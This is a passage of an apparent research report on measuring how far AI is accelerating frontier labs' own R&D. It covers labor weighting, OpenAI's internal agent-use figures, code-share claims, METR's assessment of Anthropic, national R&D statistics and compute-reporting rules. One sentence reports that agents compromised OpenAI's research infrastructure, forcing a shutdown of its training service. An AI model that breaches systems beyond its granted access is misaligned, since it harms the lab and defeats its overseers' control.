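Even with the proper index, the problem remains if the analyst values old grants at today's share price. A lab might have 200 early hires and 800 later ones, all equally skilled. If the early hires stay and the later group doubles, effective labor grows 1.8-fold. But if old grants make each early hire appear to earn 20 times as much as a later one, the index grows only 1.17-fold, because most of the weight falls on the group that didn't grow. The $232.5 billion gross value of Anthropic's employee equity is an especially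 poor basis for weights. It is more than 50 times the company's annualized third-quarter stock pay, and EconoTimes notes that it includes unvested shares and ignores what employees must pay to exercise their options.

### Weights that don't depend on current pay

Years of experience are easy to collect from profiles, but they predict performance poorly. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review of personnel research put the correlation between experience and job performance at 0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in performance. The review covered many occupations, and experience might matter more for running large training jobs, where mistakes are expensive, or less in a field whose methods change every year.

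A publication record is closer to research output than pay is. Daniel Acuna and colleagues reported in 2012 that neuroscientists' records predicted about two thirds of the variation in their h-index five years later. The h-index measures how many well-cited papers a scientist has. Much of that accuracy arose because an h-index can never fall, so the current value sets a minimum for the later one. Publication records can also mislead at frontier labs, because a researcher who stops publishing may be contributing more than before.

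Fixed-wage weights are the most practical choice. The analyst takes the pay ratios between groups from one base year and applies them to every year's headcounts. BLS does the reverse in its Employment Cost Index, holding the mix of jobs fixed to isolate changes in pay. In the two-group example, fixed weights give the same 1.4-fold growth as the Törnqvist index, and tripling the share price would not change the result.

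Base salaries from visa filings can supply the ratios. At OpenAI, a research scientist would count as 1.4 software engineers. This ratio probably understates the skill gap between the best-paid staff and the rest, because stock awards tend to be more unequal than salaries. A careful study would therefore repeat the calculation with a much larger ratio. Fixed weights also miss any change in quality within a group. No public dataset links the pay, experience or papers of individual researchers at a frontier lab to what they achieved there, so none of these weights has been tested directly.

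## The labs' own use of AI models in research

Headcount and pay cover only human work. By 2026, researchers at the leading labs were delegating coding, debugging and the monitoring of training runs to AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps. The agents' contribution is m in the accounting equation, the most important number for an attribution study. Unless someone measures it directly, it can't be separated from the other factors in the residual.

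Company accounts don't separately record a lab's use of its own models in research. When a customer pays to use a model, the payment appears as revenue, but a researcher's use inside the lab brings in no revenue, and its cost is included in the lab's total compute spending. Headcount and wage figures don't include AI agents either, though an agent may do work that would otherwise have needed another employee.

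Surveying staff doesn't solve the problem. METR (2026) considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and respondents' poor calibration. Experiments have also become harder to run. When METR (2026) tried to time software developers with and without AI, a growing number declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. The recorded times were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

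### OpenAI's figures for August 2026

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on internal model use, in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026). It valued its researchers' use of coding agents at API prices, the rates that outside developers pay.

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Median daily use | Over $600 | Inference by the middle person when OpenAI ranks its research organization by agent use |
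| 90th percentile of daily use | Over $7,000 | The same, for a person who uses more than 90% of colleagues do |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | Total running time of agents, in eight-hour days, divided by human labor |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 | Experiments divided by the number of people running them |

"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the others. The figures cover most but not all agent use. Agents' total running time was below human working time before June, so the ratio of agent time to human time at least tripled in under three months.

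The rise in experiments per person looks the closest of the four to research output, but OpenAI cautions that its available compute also grew significantly after 2025. If compute grew faster than staff, each person could have run more experiments without any help from agents. The measure also doesn't account for the size of experiments and excludes people who ran none. If agents allow newcomers to run one or two experiments each, the total rises but the average per person may fall.

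OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by type of work, using a taxonomy that Epoch AI built from published literature and brainstorming. The taxonomy divides more than sixty research tasks into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Each task has a score from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. In January 2026, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Researchers were also posting fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours. Some of the agents' work therefore replaces help from colleagues, and a count of code or experiments would miss this.

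### How fast the use is growing

Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices, has recently been doubling about once a month. The estimate comes from breakpoint fits, which usually draw straight lines through the logarithm of the series, estimate from the data when the slope changes, and take the doubling time from the slope of the last line.

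Two points on OpenAI's chart give a similar result. The investor Tunguz puts the median at $14 a day in late March, so it rose about 43-fold in four and a half months, doubling about every 26 days.

The last stretch of the curve may not be a trend, though. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that a jump in late July came when staff got access to a new model. A one-time switch like that would steepen the end of the curve but wouldn't help predict the following months. On July 20, OpenAI also shut down the service it used for training, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and teams then had to rebuild their workflows under tighter restrictions. Some of August's agent use may have gone into that rebuilding. In any case, monthly doubling can't last, since within a year it would take the median from $600 a day to $2.5 million a day.

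An attribution study requires total use, which depends on the mean rather than the median. If use follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), OpenAI's two percentiles imply a mean of about $3,800 per person per day, more than six times the median. For a hypothetical research organization of 1,000 people working 250 days a year, that is $0.94 billion a year at list prices. If half of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 went to development, agent use at August's rate would equal about 4% of that half, and two more doublings would raise the share to 15%.

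### Dollars and tokens

List prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's figures don't show what it pays to run the models for its own staff. If OpenAI earned a 70% margin on API sales, $600 of use at list prices would cost it $180.

A user's settings can matter even more. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer whose agents ran up that bill at list prices. Other settings would have cut it to about $300,000. Prices also change over time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, an index of token prices halved between June and September 2026, so the same spending would have bought twice as many tokens in September as in June.

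If the dollar figures were accurate, an analyst could treat agents like any other research input and weight their growth by their share of the budget. Suppose agent use grows 40-fold and rises from 0.1% to 4% of research spending. Using the average of the two shares as the weight, agents contribute 0.0205 × ln 40 = 0.08 to the growth of research output, a little over a quarter of the 0.28 residual in the report's first worked example. The contribution is modest for 40-fold growth because agent use started from almost nothing.

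Budget shares are good weights only if managers divide the money well, which is doubtful for agents. Staff who don't pay for tokens may run agents on work that isn't worth the cost, which would make 0.08 too high. But a lab that has only just learned to use agents may get much more value from them than it spends on them, in which case 0.08 is too low.

Counting tokens avoids the problem of price. In an earlier study of its own workforce, OpenAI found that the median user in research consumed 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Codex, its coding agent, accounted for 99.8% of output tokens generated inside the company. But the amount of research done per token varies. An agent that fails and retries five times uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once. If a new model solves the same problems with half as many tokens, the count falls by half but research output is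 unchanged. Large models also use more compute per token than small ones, so token counts are a poor guide to the number of chips in use.

### Agent hours

As The Rundown AI points out, the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they do, so for a staff of 100 it doesn't necessarily amount to 310 extra colleagues. The table shows how output would change if an hour of agent time were worth various fractions of an hour of human time, with a weight of 0.4 for labor.

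| Value of an agent hour, in human hours | Growth in effective labor | Contribution to research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 times | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 times | 0.37 |
| 1 | 4.1 times | 0.56 |

No public information narrows this range much. Even a correct average would become outdated as researchers used more agents, because a researcher who already has to check the work of three agents probably gains less from a fourth than from the first. The number of agent-workdays can also fall when models improve. If OpenAI made its models run twice as fast, the agents would finish the same work in half the time, and the number would drop.

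### Share of code

Anthropic and Google have mostly described their internal use of AI by the share of their code it writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's figure, and MobileSyrup's *AI is generating most of Google's code* reports that Google's was 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024. Human engineers review Google's AI-written code.

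AI could write 80% of a lab's code whether or not the total amount of code grew. If people wrote as much code as before and AI added the rest, the total would be five times what it was. If AI only replaced code that people used to write, the total would be unchanged, and the gain would be whatever the staff did with the time they saved.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guesses that even when AI writes 90% of the code, engineers are probably less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. A discussion on its blog raises the same objection to any measure of the "fraction of work done by AIs", since having AI changes which work a company does.

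Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If that increase is per person and Claude wrote 80% of the code, each person was still writing 1.6 times as much code themselves as before. That is hard to believe of staff who hand most of their coding to Claude, so the two figures probably cover different code or different periods, or define authorship differently.

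Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modeled what the eightfold increase would mean for research. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's output in every model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and some commenters on Kwa's LessWrong post cited bottlenecks elsewhere in research and wasted code.

A simple calculation shows how much the gain from extra code depends on its quality. Suppose coding makes up a third of research effort, and a researcher's output varies with the amount of code raised to the power of one third. Eight times as much code then doubles output. If the average line is worth half as much as before, the increase is equivalent to 4 times as much code, and output rises to 1.6 times its original level. If the average line is worth a quarter as much, output rises to 1.3 times its original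 level.

### Success on tasks

A success rate measures useful work better than any measure of volume does. In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved complex inference code, the software that runs finished models.

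To turn these rates into time saved, an analyst also needs to know how long people spend checking the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to start again if the agent fails. The average saving in hours is then 3 × success rate − 0.5.

| Success rate | Average time saved on a three-hour task |
|---|---|
| 79% | 1.9 hours |
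| 46% | 0.9 hours |
| 25% | 0.25 hours |

Using the agent would waste time if its success rate were below 17%. Many successes also take more human work than the example allows for. In the OpenAI data for the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate and whose outcome OpenAI could establish, and an AI classifier judged the outcomes. As models improve, people give them harder work. OpenAI sorts tasks by the time a human would need, but this removes only some of the effect, since two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The success rate could therefore stay flat even if the models had improved a lot.

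### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said about speed-up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a model into engineering and research, and the company has much better evidence for engineering. Its broadest figure, released in September 2026, is that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If the work Claude led took up no human time, and people did the other 74% at their old pace, output would rise to 1.35 times its old level. But people also use Claude in the work they lead themselves, and supervising Claude takes time, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

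Anthropic had earlier claimed that Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model that spring, made its staff about four times as productive. It estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts both numbers. Its author guesses that speeding up each person's work about 5-fold would double progress, and interprets a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about 8-fold.

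Most of this disagreement is about the weight on labor, w_L. If AI multiplies effective labor by s, it multiplies research output by s^w_L.

| Labor speed-up needed to double progress | Implied weight on labor | Effect of a fourfold speed-up on progress |
|---|---|---|
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 0.19 | 1.3 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 0.43 | 1.8 times |

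Staff accounted for 25% to 28% of two Chinese labs' spending on staff and development compute, which falls between the first two rows. Even a perfect survey of productivity would not answer this question.

In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was a factor of just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early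 warning threshold.

Anthropic let METR's staff work inside the company for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest there is to an attribution study of a frontier lab, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own capability index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

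METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration (also reported in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which is a share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If progress runs at twice the old rate, AI accounts for 0.8 of 2.0, or 40% of the total. AI's share would be 18% at 1.3 times the old rate and 53% at 3 times. These figures assume that AI contributed nothing to the earlier pace.

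Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

By contrast, Google DeepMind concluded in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organizational investment. Because the share of code written by AI tripled across Google in eighteen months, the lab's finding is good evidence against using that share to measure speed-up.

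A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, November 29). Gains after October might explain the difference between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something broader than a faster pace. Both statements could also be true of the same period. If new ideas were getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, and AI's contribution would have kept the index steady, so "no speed-up" doesn't imply m = 0.

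### Counting the agents' chips twice

Estimates of development compute often start from a lab's whole compute bill and subtract the cost of serving customers. The remainder covers experiments and final training runs, but also the chips that run agents for the staff. Even an analyst with a good estimate of what agents contribute could therefore easily count them twice by adding that estimate to the remainder.

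In the first year, a hypothetical lab uses 100 units of compute for experiments and none for agents. In the second year, it uses 240 for experiments and 60 for agents. Total compute therefore triples, while experimental compute grows 2.4-fold. Final runs are small enough to ignore. Research output triples, effective human labor grows 1.5-fold, and the weights are again 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for labor. The agents' work is equivalent to enlarging the research staff by 50%, so m = 0.4 × ln 1.5 = 0.16.

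| How the analyst counts agents | Compute | Human labor | AI assistance | Residual | Residual as share of output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only as AI assistance | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 23% |
| Also in compute | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 10% |
| Also in compute and in labor | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.05 | −4% |

The first row is correct. In the second, the agents' 60 units also raise the compute term by 0.13, which removes more than half of the true residual. The third row adds an equally easy mistake. The analyst adjusts effective labor upward because staff in a survey report producing 1.5 times as much with AI, and the inputs then account for more growth than took place.

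An analyst who has no estimate of m and treats the whole remainder as experimental compute gets a residual of 0.28. This is close to the correct 0.25 only because two errors nearly cancel. The residual includes the agents' contribution of 0.16, and it omits 0.13 that the compute term wrongly includes.

Subtracting the agents' chips before calculating the growth of experimental compute fixes the problem, but it requires the lab's own records. Monitoring should be counted separately because it produces no research and, according to The Rundown AI, adds about 20% to the inference it covers. If the 60 units include monitoring at that rate, 10 of them were used to monitor the other 50.

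An analyst also cannot assume that the agents' share is stable, because labs reallocate chips quickly. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August, the chips allocated to them in the reinforcement learning work it analyzed fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of that lost allocation went to other models.

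## How national statistics record AI development

Labs can refuse to tell researchers how much they spend on development, but US law requires American labs selected for the Census Bureau's annual survey of business research to answer it. This survey and similar ones run by other governments collect figures on research spending and staff, two of the inputs an attribution study needs. However, statistical agencies publish only totals for groups of companies, and their definitions predate large AI training runs.

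### What counts as research

Most governments take their definition of research and development (R&D) from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Frascati Manual 2015* defines R&D as creative and systematic work to increase knowledge or find new applications for it. The work must also be novel, uncertain in its outcome, and transferable or reproducible. Most of a lab's work on new models would fall under experimental development, which uses and adds to existing knowledge to create or improve products.

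Software is among the main subjects on which users of the manual ask for clarification. OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft supplement, goes through a machine-learning project stage by stage. (OECD later published a final version under the same title.)

| Stage | Does it count as R&D? |
|---|---|
| Planning | Yes, where the questions are technical |
| Preparing data | Only if the work belongs entirely to an R&D project |
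| Designing and training the model | Usually experimental development at best |
| Evaluation | If it settles a technical uncertainty that the project depends on |
| Deployment | Only if technical uncertainty remains |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Presumably not, unless the model has to be rebuilt |

A frontier training run should qualify as R&D, because nobody knows beforehand how capable the model will be. But the OECD excludes work that only customizes, imitates or reverse-engineers software already in use, so a company that spent the same amount reproducing a rival's model might have to leave that run out of its R&D figures.

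The draft also warns that automation could make these stages routine, and routine work doesn't count as R&D. If agents took over many of a lab's experiments, its official R&D spending could fall while its research output grew.

### The US survey and its AI figure

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) runs the US survey with the Census Bureau. For 2023, they sampled 46,000 of 1,157,000 companies, including every company known to do large amounts of R&D. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* gives the 2023 total. The total's relative standard error, which measures sampling uncertainty, was 0.27%, or about $2 billion.

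Companies' interpretations of "research" may cause larger errors, but NCSES doesn't estimate their size. In the 2023 survey, some companies removed spending that didn't meet the definition, which noticeably lowered the total. NCSES did not revise earlier years, so the published growth of 4.4% from 2022 is too low.

In the survey, companies report how much of their R&D focused on particular technologies, including AI. NCSES's *U.S. business R&D performed, by selected industry and technology focus* puts AI at $28.9 billion in 2021, just under 5% of all business R&D, and software at 43%. The categories overlap, so a company can report the same project under both.

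The AI figure is much less certain than the total. NCSES marks it with an "i", which means that more than half of the estimate comes from filling in missing answers and reweighting for companies that didn't respond. The table gives no standard error for the AI figure, though NCSES supplies these on request. The relative standard error is at most 50%, because NCSES would have used an "r" if it had been higher. At exactly 50%, a 90% confidence interval would run from about $5 billion to $53 billion. The true sampling error is probably far smaller, since the biggest spenders are always in the sample.

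The 2021 figure also predates ChatGPT. OpenAI alone reported $19.2 billion of research and development costs in 2025, two thirds of what all American companies spent on AI R&D in 2021. The St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) describes AI-related R&D spending as surging. Manufacturers, including chip makers, accounted for 37% of the 2021 AI total, so the figure does not measure spending by AI labs alone.

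### Surveys in other countries

In Britain, the Office for National Statistics runs the equivalent survey. In 2022 it compared its results with companies' claims for tax relief, concluded that it had been missing many small firms, and raised its estimate of business R&D in 2020 by more than half. That error is far larger than would be expected from a sampling error of 0.27%.

European Union countries run their own surveys under common rules and send the results to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Eurostat also collects data on companies' use of AI, but this measures adoption rather than development. To estimate AI investment in EU countries, the OECD's *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (2025) multiplies investment categories by "AI intensity coefficients" based on patents, academic programs and workforce data. If a country invests €100 billion in software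 and the coefficient is 5%, the estimate is €5 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on how well these data track spending on AI.

China uses nearly the same definition of R&D as the OECD. *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026), the annual bulletin from China's National Bureau of Statistics, reports 3.93 trillion yuan of R&D spending in 2025, of which companies accounted for 77%. It has no separate total for AI.

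### One training run in the national accounts

Countries calculate gross domestic product (GDP) under the System of National Accounts, an international standard. The standard treats R&D and software as investment if they will be useful for more than one accounting period, usually a year. It treats purchases that a company uses up in production, such as electricity, as intermediate consumption. Company accounts follow different rules and usually record research costs as expenses when they arise.

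Suppose a lab rents $100 million of computing for a training run and pays $50 million to the staff who work on it. Renting the chips is an ordinary purchase of cloud services, but if statisticians classify the run as R&D, they value the result at its production cost and record an investment of $150 million. If the cloud company buys nothing from other firms, it adds $100 million to GDP and the lab adds $50 million, which together equal the investment.

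If statisticians instead treat the run as an operating cost, they record no investment. The cloud company still adds $100 million, but the lab uses up $100 million of services and produces nothing that counts as output, so the run adds nothing to GDP. The lab's bills and chip use are the same in both cases.

The same compute bill can end up in several places:

- **Experiments and failed runs** count as R&D investment along with the final run, if they belong to the same research project. The accounts don't separate them.
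- **A finished model** may count as software. Statisticians have to avoid recording the same cost as both software and R&D, and models that a lab replaces within a year are hard to classify as lasting assets.
- **Serving customers** is intermediate consumption if the lab rents the chips.
- **Buying chips** is investment in equipment by whoever owns them, usually a cloud company.
- **Running agents for research staff** would be a cost of R&D, though no agency publishes it separately.

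The cost of developing those agents is harder to classify. The OECD draft advises companies to count software used in research only to the extent that it serves research, and to subtract the cost of software that earns revenue on its own. Researchers at a lab often use the same model the lab sells to customers. Under this rule, most of the cost of building that model would not count as an input to the research it helps with.

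These investments add up to a stock of R&D capital, which statisticians reduce each year as older knowledge loses value. The stock held by American nonfinancial corporations was worth $3.14 trillion in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Nonresidential Research and Development, Current Cost Basis, Level*. No part of that total can be traced to a particular lab.

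### What the 2025 standard changes

The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new version of the System of National Accounts in March 2025. It lists AI as a separate type of software and treats data as an asset that companies produce. The previous version, from 2008, counted databases as assets but left out most of the cost of obtaining the data in them.

The new rules would count spending on collecting and labeling training data as investment, unless statisticians had already counted it as part of R&D. A lab that gathered text from the web would record the cost of gathering it, which could be far below the text's value to the lab.

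The new category for AI won't separate frontier models from other AI programs. The draft definition that the OECD quotes covers programs that emulate human recognition, reasoning, communication and prediction, which could include a bank's fraud detector as well as a chatbot.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, has counted software as investment since 1999 and R&D since 2013. It usually makes large changes in comprehensive updates, about every five years. The last was in 2023, before the new standard existed, so its main accounts still have no line for AI or for data as the new standard defines them.

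BEA researchers have experimented with measuring investment in data, however. In 2022, José Bayoán Santiago Calderón and Dylan Rassier used online job postings to estimate how much time employees spend producing data, and valued that time at its cost. They estimated that American businesses invested $186 billion in their own data in 2021. The method could be extended to AI development, but it is based on labor costs, and a lab's largest cost is compute.

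### Why a lab doesn't show up

Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. The Census Bureau may not reveal an individual company's answers, so NCSES leaves a table cell blank if its value would reveal them. The more a few labs dominate an activity, the more likely its cell is to be blank.

No industry code exists for companies that train frontier models, so even published industry totals don't show the labs separately. NCSES assigns each company to the line of business in which it does the most R&D. Google DeepMind's work would be part of Alphabet's total, and an independent lab could fall under software publishing, computer services or scientific research, depending on how it describes itself.

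Rented compute is equally hard to find. In the survey, it is one of the lab's many R&D costs. The chips belong to a cloud company that may do little research with them. Even companies that own chips seem to report few of them as research assets. In 2023, the US information sector reported only $7.8 billion of capital spending for R&D, although Meta alone spent about $28 billion on capital that year. A data center that serves both customers and researchers doesn't fit the survey's categories well.

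National statistics also divide a lab's R&D by country. The American survey's main total covers only R&D performed in the United States, so work by DeepMind's researchers in London belongs in the British figures. When a British subsidiary does research for its American parent, Britain records the work and the United States may record only a payment. A foreign-owned company in the American survey treats its owner as an unrelated party.

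The figures also arrive late. After the 2023 results, NCSES scheduled its next release for October 29, 2026, almost 22 months after the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that frontier capability rose by about 14 points a year over that period. China published its total for 2025 in October 2026, and *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (Gibson, 2026) reports OECD data for 2025 on the largest corporate R&D investors. Both sources appeared sooner after the year they cover, but neither separates out the labs' research inputs.

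Sampling also lags behind new companies. NCSES drew its 2023 sample from the 2022 business register and used up to five years of past R&D data to judge companies' size, so a lab that grows several-fold in a year may have the wrong weight in the sample or be missing from it.

### How taxes affect the answers

Companies often answer surveys using the research records they keep for tax purposes. In the United States, a tax credit encourages them to classify work as research, and it can cover rented computers. But from 2022, companies had to spread their deductions for research, explicitly including software development, over five years for domestic work and fifteen for foreign work. The slower deductions gave them a reason to classify less work as research, until Congress restored immediate deductions for domestic research in 2025.

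The stricter rule took effect just before some companies removed spending from their survey answers for 2023. The timing suggests a connection, but the companies may have been correcting old mistakes.

Britain extended its R&D tax relief to cloud computing and data licenses in 2023, which gave companies a reason to track their spending on both. Under British tax guidance, software testing counts as R&D if the results feed back into development, but not if the tests only confirm that a finished product works. By that standard, the same model evaluation would count as R&D if it led the lab to retrain the model but not if it were run as a final check.

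Some companies don't separate research from product maintenance. The OECD draft cites Amazon, which told the US securities regulator that it couldn't do so precisely. Amazon may still give the Census Bureau a separate figure for research, but outsiders can't compare it with what the company reports to the regulator.

### What researchers can use

Economy-wide totals are the strongest part of the official record. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) reports the total for all sectors, of which businesses performed 77%. SSTI's *Useful Stats* reports that business R&D reached $765 billion in 2024. Such totals help catch implausible estimates and show whether AI research is drawing staff and money from other fields.

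National statistics can't replace missing lab data, because labs spend so differently from other companies. American businesses spent about $360,000 per full-time R&D worker in 2023. Even if OpenAI had employed 10,000 people in 2025, all of them in research, its R&D costs would have been $1.9 million per person.

Official price indexes are useful for wages and general business costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes producer prices for data processing and hosting, but these cover far more than renting AI chips. BEA's price index for R&D depends heavily on input costs across the whole economy, so it is a poor guide to the price of a lab's compute. If a lab's compute bill tripled while the price of computation fell by a quarter, the amount of computation it bought would have grown fourfold. An analyst who adjusted the bill with an R&D index that rose 3% would find only 2.9-fold growth.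 With a weight of 0.6 on compute, that would understate compute's contribution by 0.19 log points.

Official labor data are more helpful. The US survey counts researchers separately from technicians and support staff, and it converts part-time research work into full-time equivalents. It also collects salaries as a share of R&D costs, which could serve as a labor weight for the industry. Federal wage data can provide fixed pay ratios for a wage-weighted index. The OECD draft suggests counting engineers who plan or direct R&D as researchers and junior programmers who carry it out as technicians. Labs that call everyone a "member of technical staff" could apply the same distinction.

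Some researchers can use the individual answers behind the published tables. In the United States, they must submit a proposal to the Census Bureau, which considers its scientific merit, feasibility, benefit to the Bureau and risk of disclosing a company's information. Approved researchers work with the records in one of the government's secure data centers. Britain and several EU countries have similar arrangements.

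With this access, a researcher could compare companies' payroll records with commercial headcounts and publish the average error for a large group of AI developers. They could also estimate how much R&D output depends on staff and on other spending across hundreds of companies. Publishing a result for OpenAI or Anthropic alone would almost certainly break the confidentiality rules, and a group of four or five labs might also be too small. Even the confidential records may not contain a direct measure of AI's contribution, because the key variables that NCSES lists for 2023 include neither chip-hours nor companies' use of their own AI models.

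## What compute reporting rules disclose

Government surveys of business research cover money and staff, but a few AI safety rules deal with compute directly. Most of them set a training compute threshold above which a developer has to report to a government or publish safety documents. So far, these rules have produced almost no public figures.

### The American order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training, the security of their models and the results of safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

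The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second. The order didn't specify a number format, so the threshold could be about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed or 100,000 at 16-bit speed. Reports on clusters would have been more useful to an attribution study than reports on models, because clusters run experiments as well as final training runs. But the order didn't require cloud companies to report which labs rented their chips.

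In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring companies to report large training runs quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to notify the Bureau of any run above 10^26 operations that it had conducted or planned for the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer detailed questions. The rule applied whether or not the developer released the model, so it would have covered failed runs and models that a lab kept internal. The Bureau wouldn't have been required to ask for the exact amount of compute, though it could have done so.

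President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation halted the requirements immediately, and the quarterly rule never took effect.

The government had already collected some data through a mandatory survey, which the Bureau sent on January 26, 2024, to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. The answers are confidential by law unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. The Bureau has published none of them, and it isn't publicly known whether any agency still uses them. Eight months after the survey, the Bureau estimated in its proposal that "between zero and 15" companies were above the thresholds. It cited a public tally by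 Epoch AI for its statement that the model threshold exceeded virtually all models in use.

### The European Union's 10^25 threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. Developers should make the estimate before the main pretraining run, so the Commission may receive it months before the model's release.

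The compute estimate a lab reports to the Commission should be accurate to within 30%. Suppose a lab reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP for one model and 1.2 × 10^26 for its successor, a 5.2-fold increase. If the two figures were off by 30% in opposite directions, true growth could be as low as 2.8-fold or as high as 9.7-fold. With two estimates rated "confident" in Epoch AI's database, the range would be roughly 1-fold to 25-fold. The Commission's files could therefore support much better estimates of compute growth than the public record can.

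Developers must also keep technical documentation for each model and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act requires this documentation to include training compute, training time and energy use. The code of practice, which developers can follow to demonstrate compliance, provides a standard form for it. This duty covers many more models, because the Commission generally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above that level. Some open-source models are exempt.

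The public gets a summary of each model's training data, with no compute figure. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list doesn't have to include their compute.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, and became enforceable a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

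### California and New York

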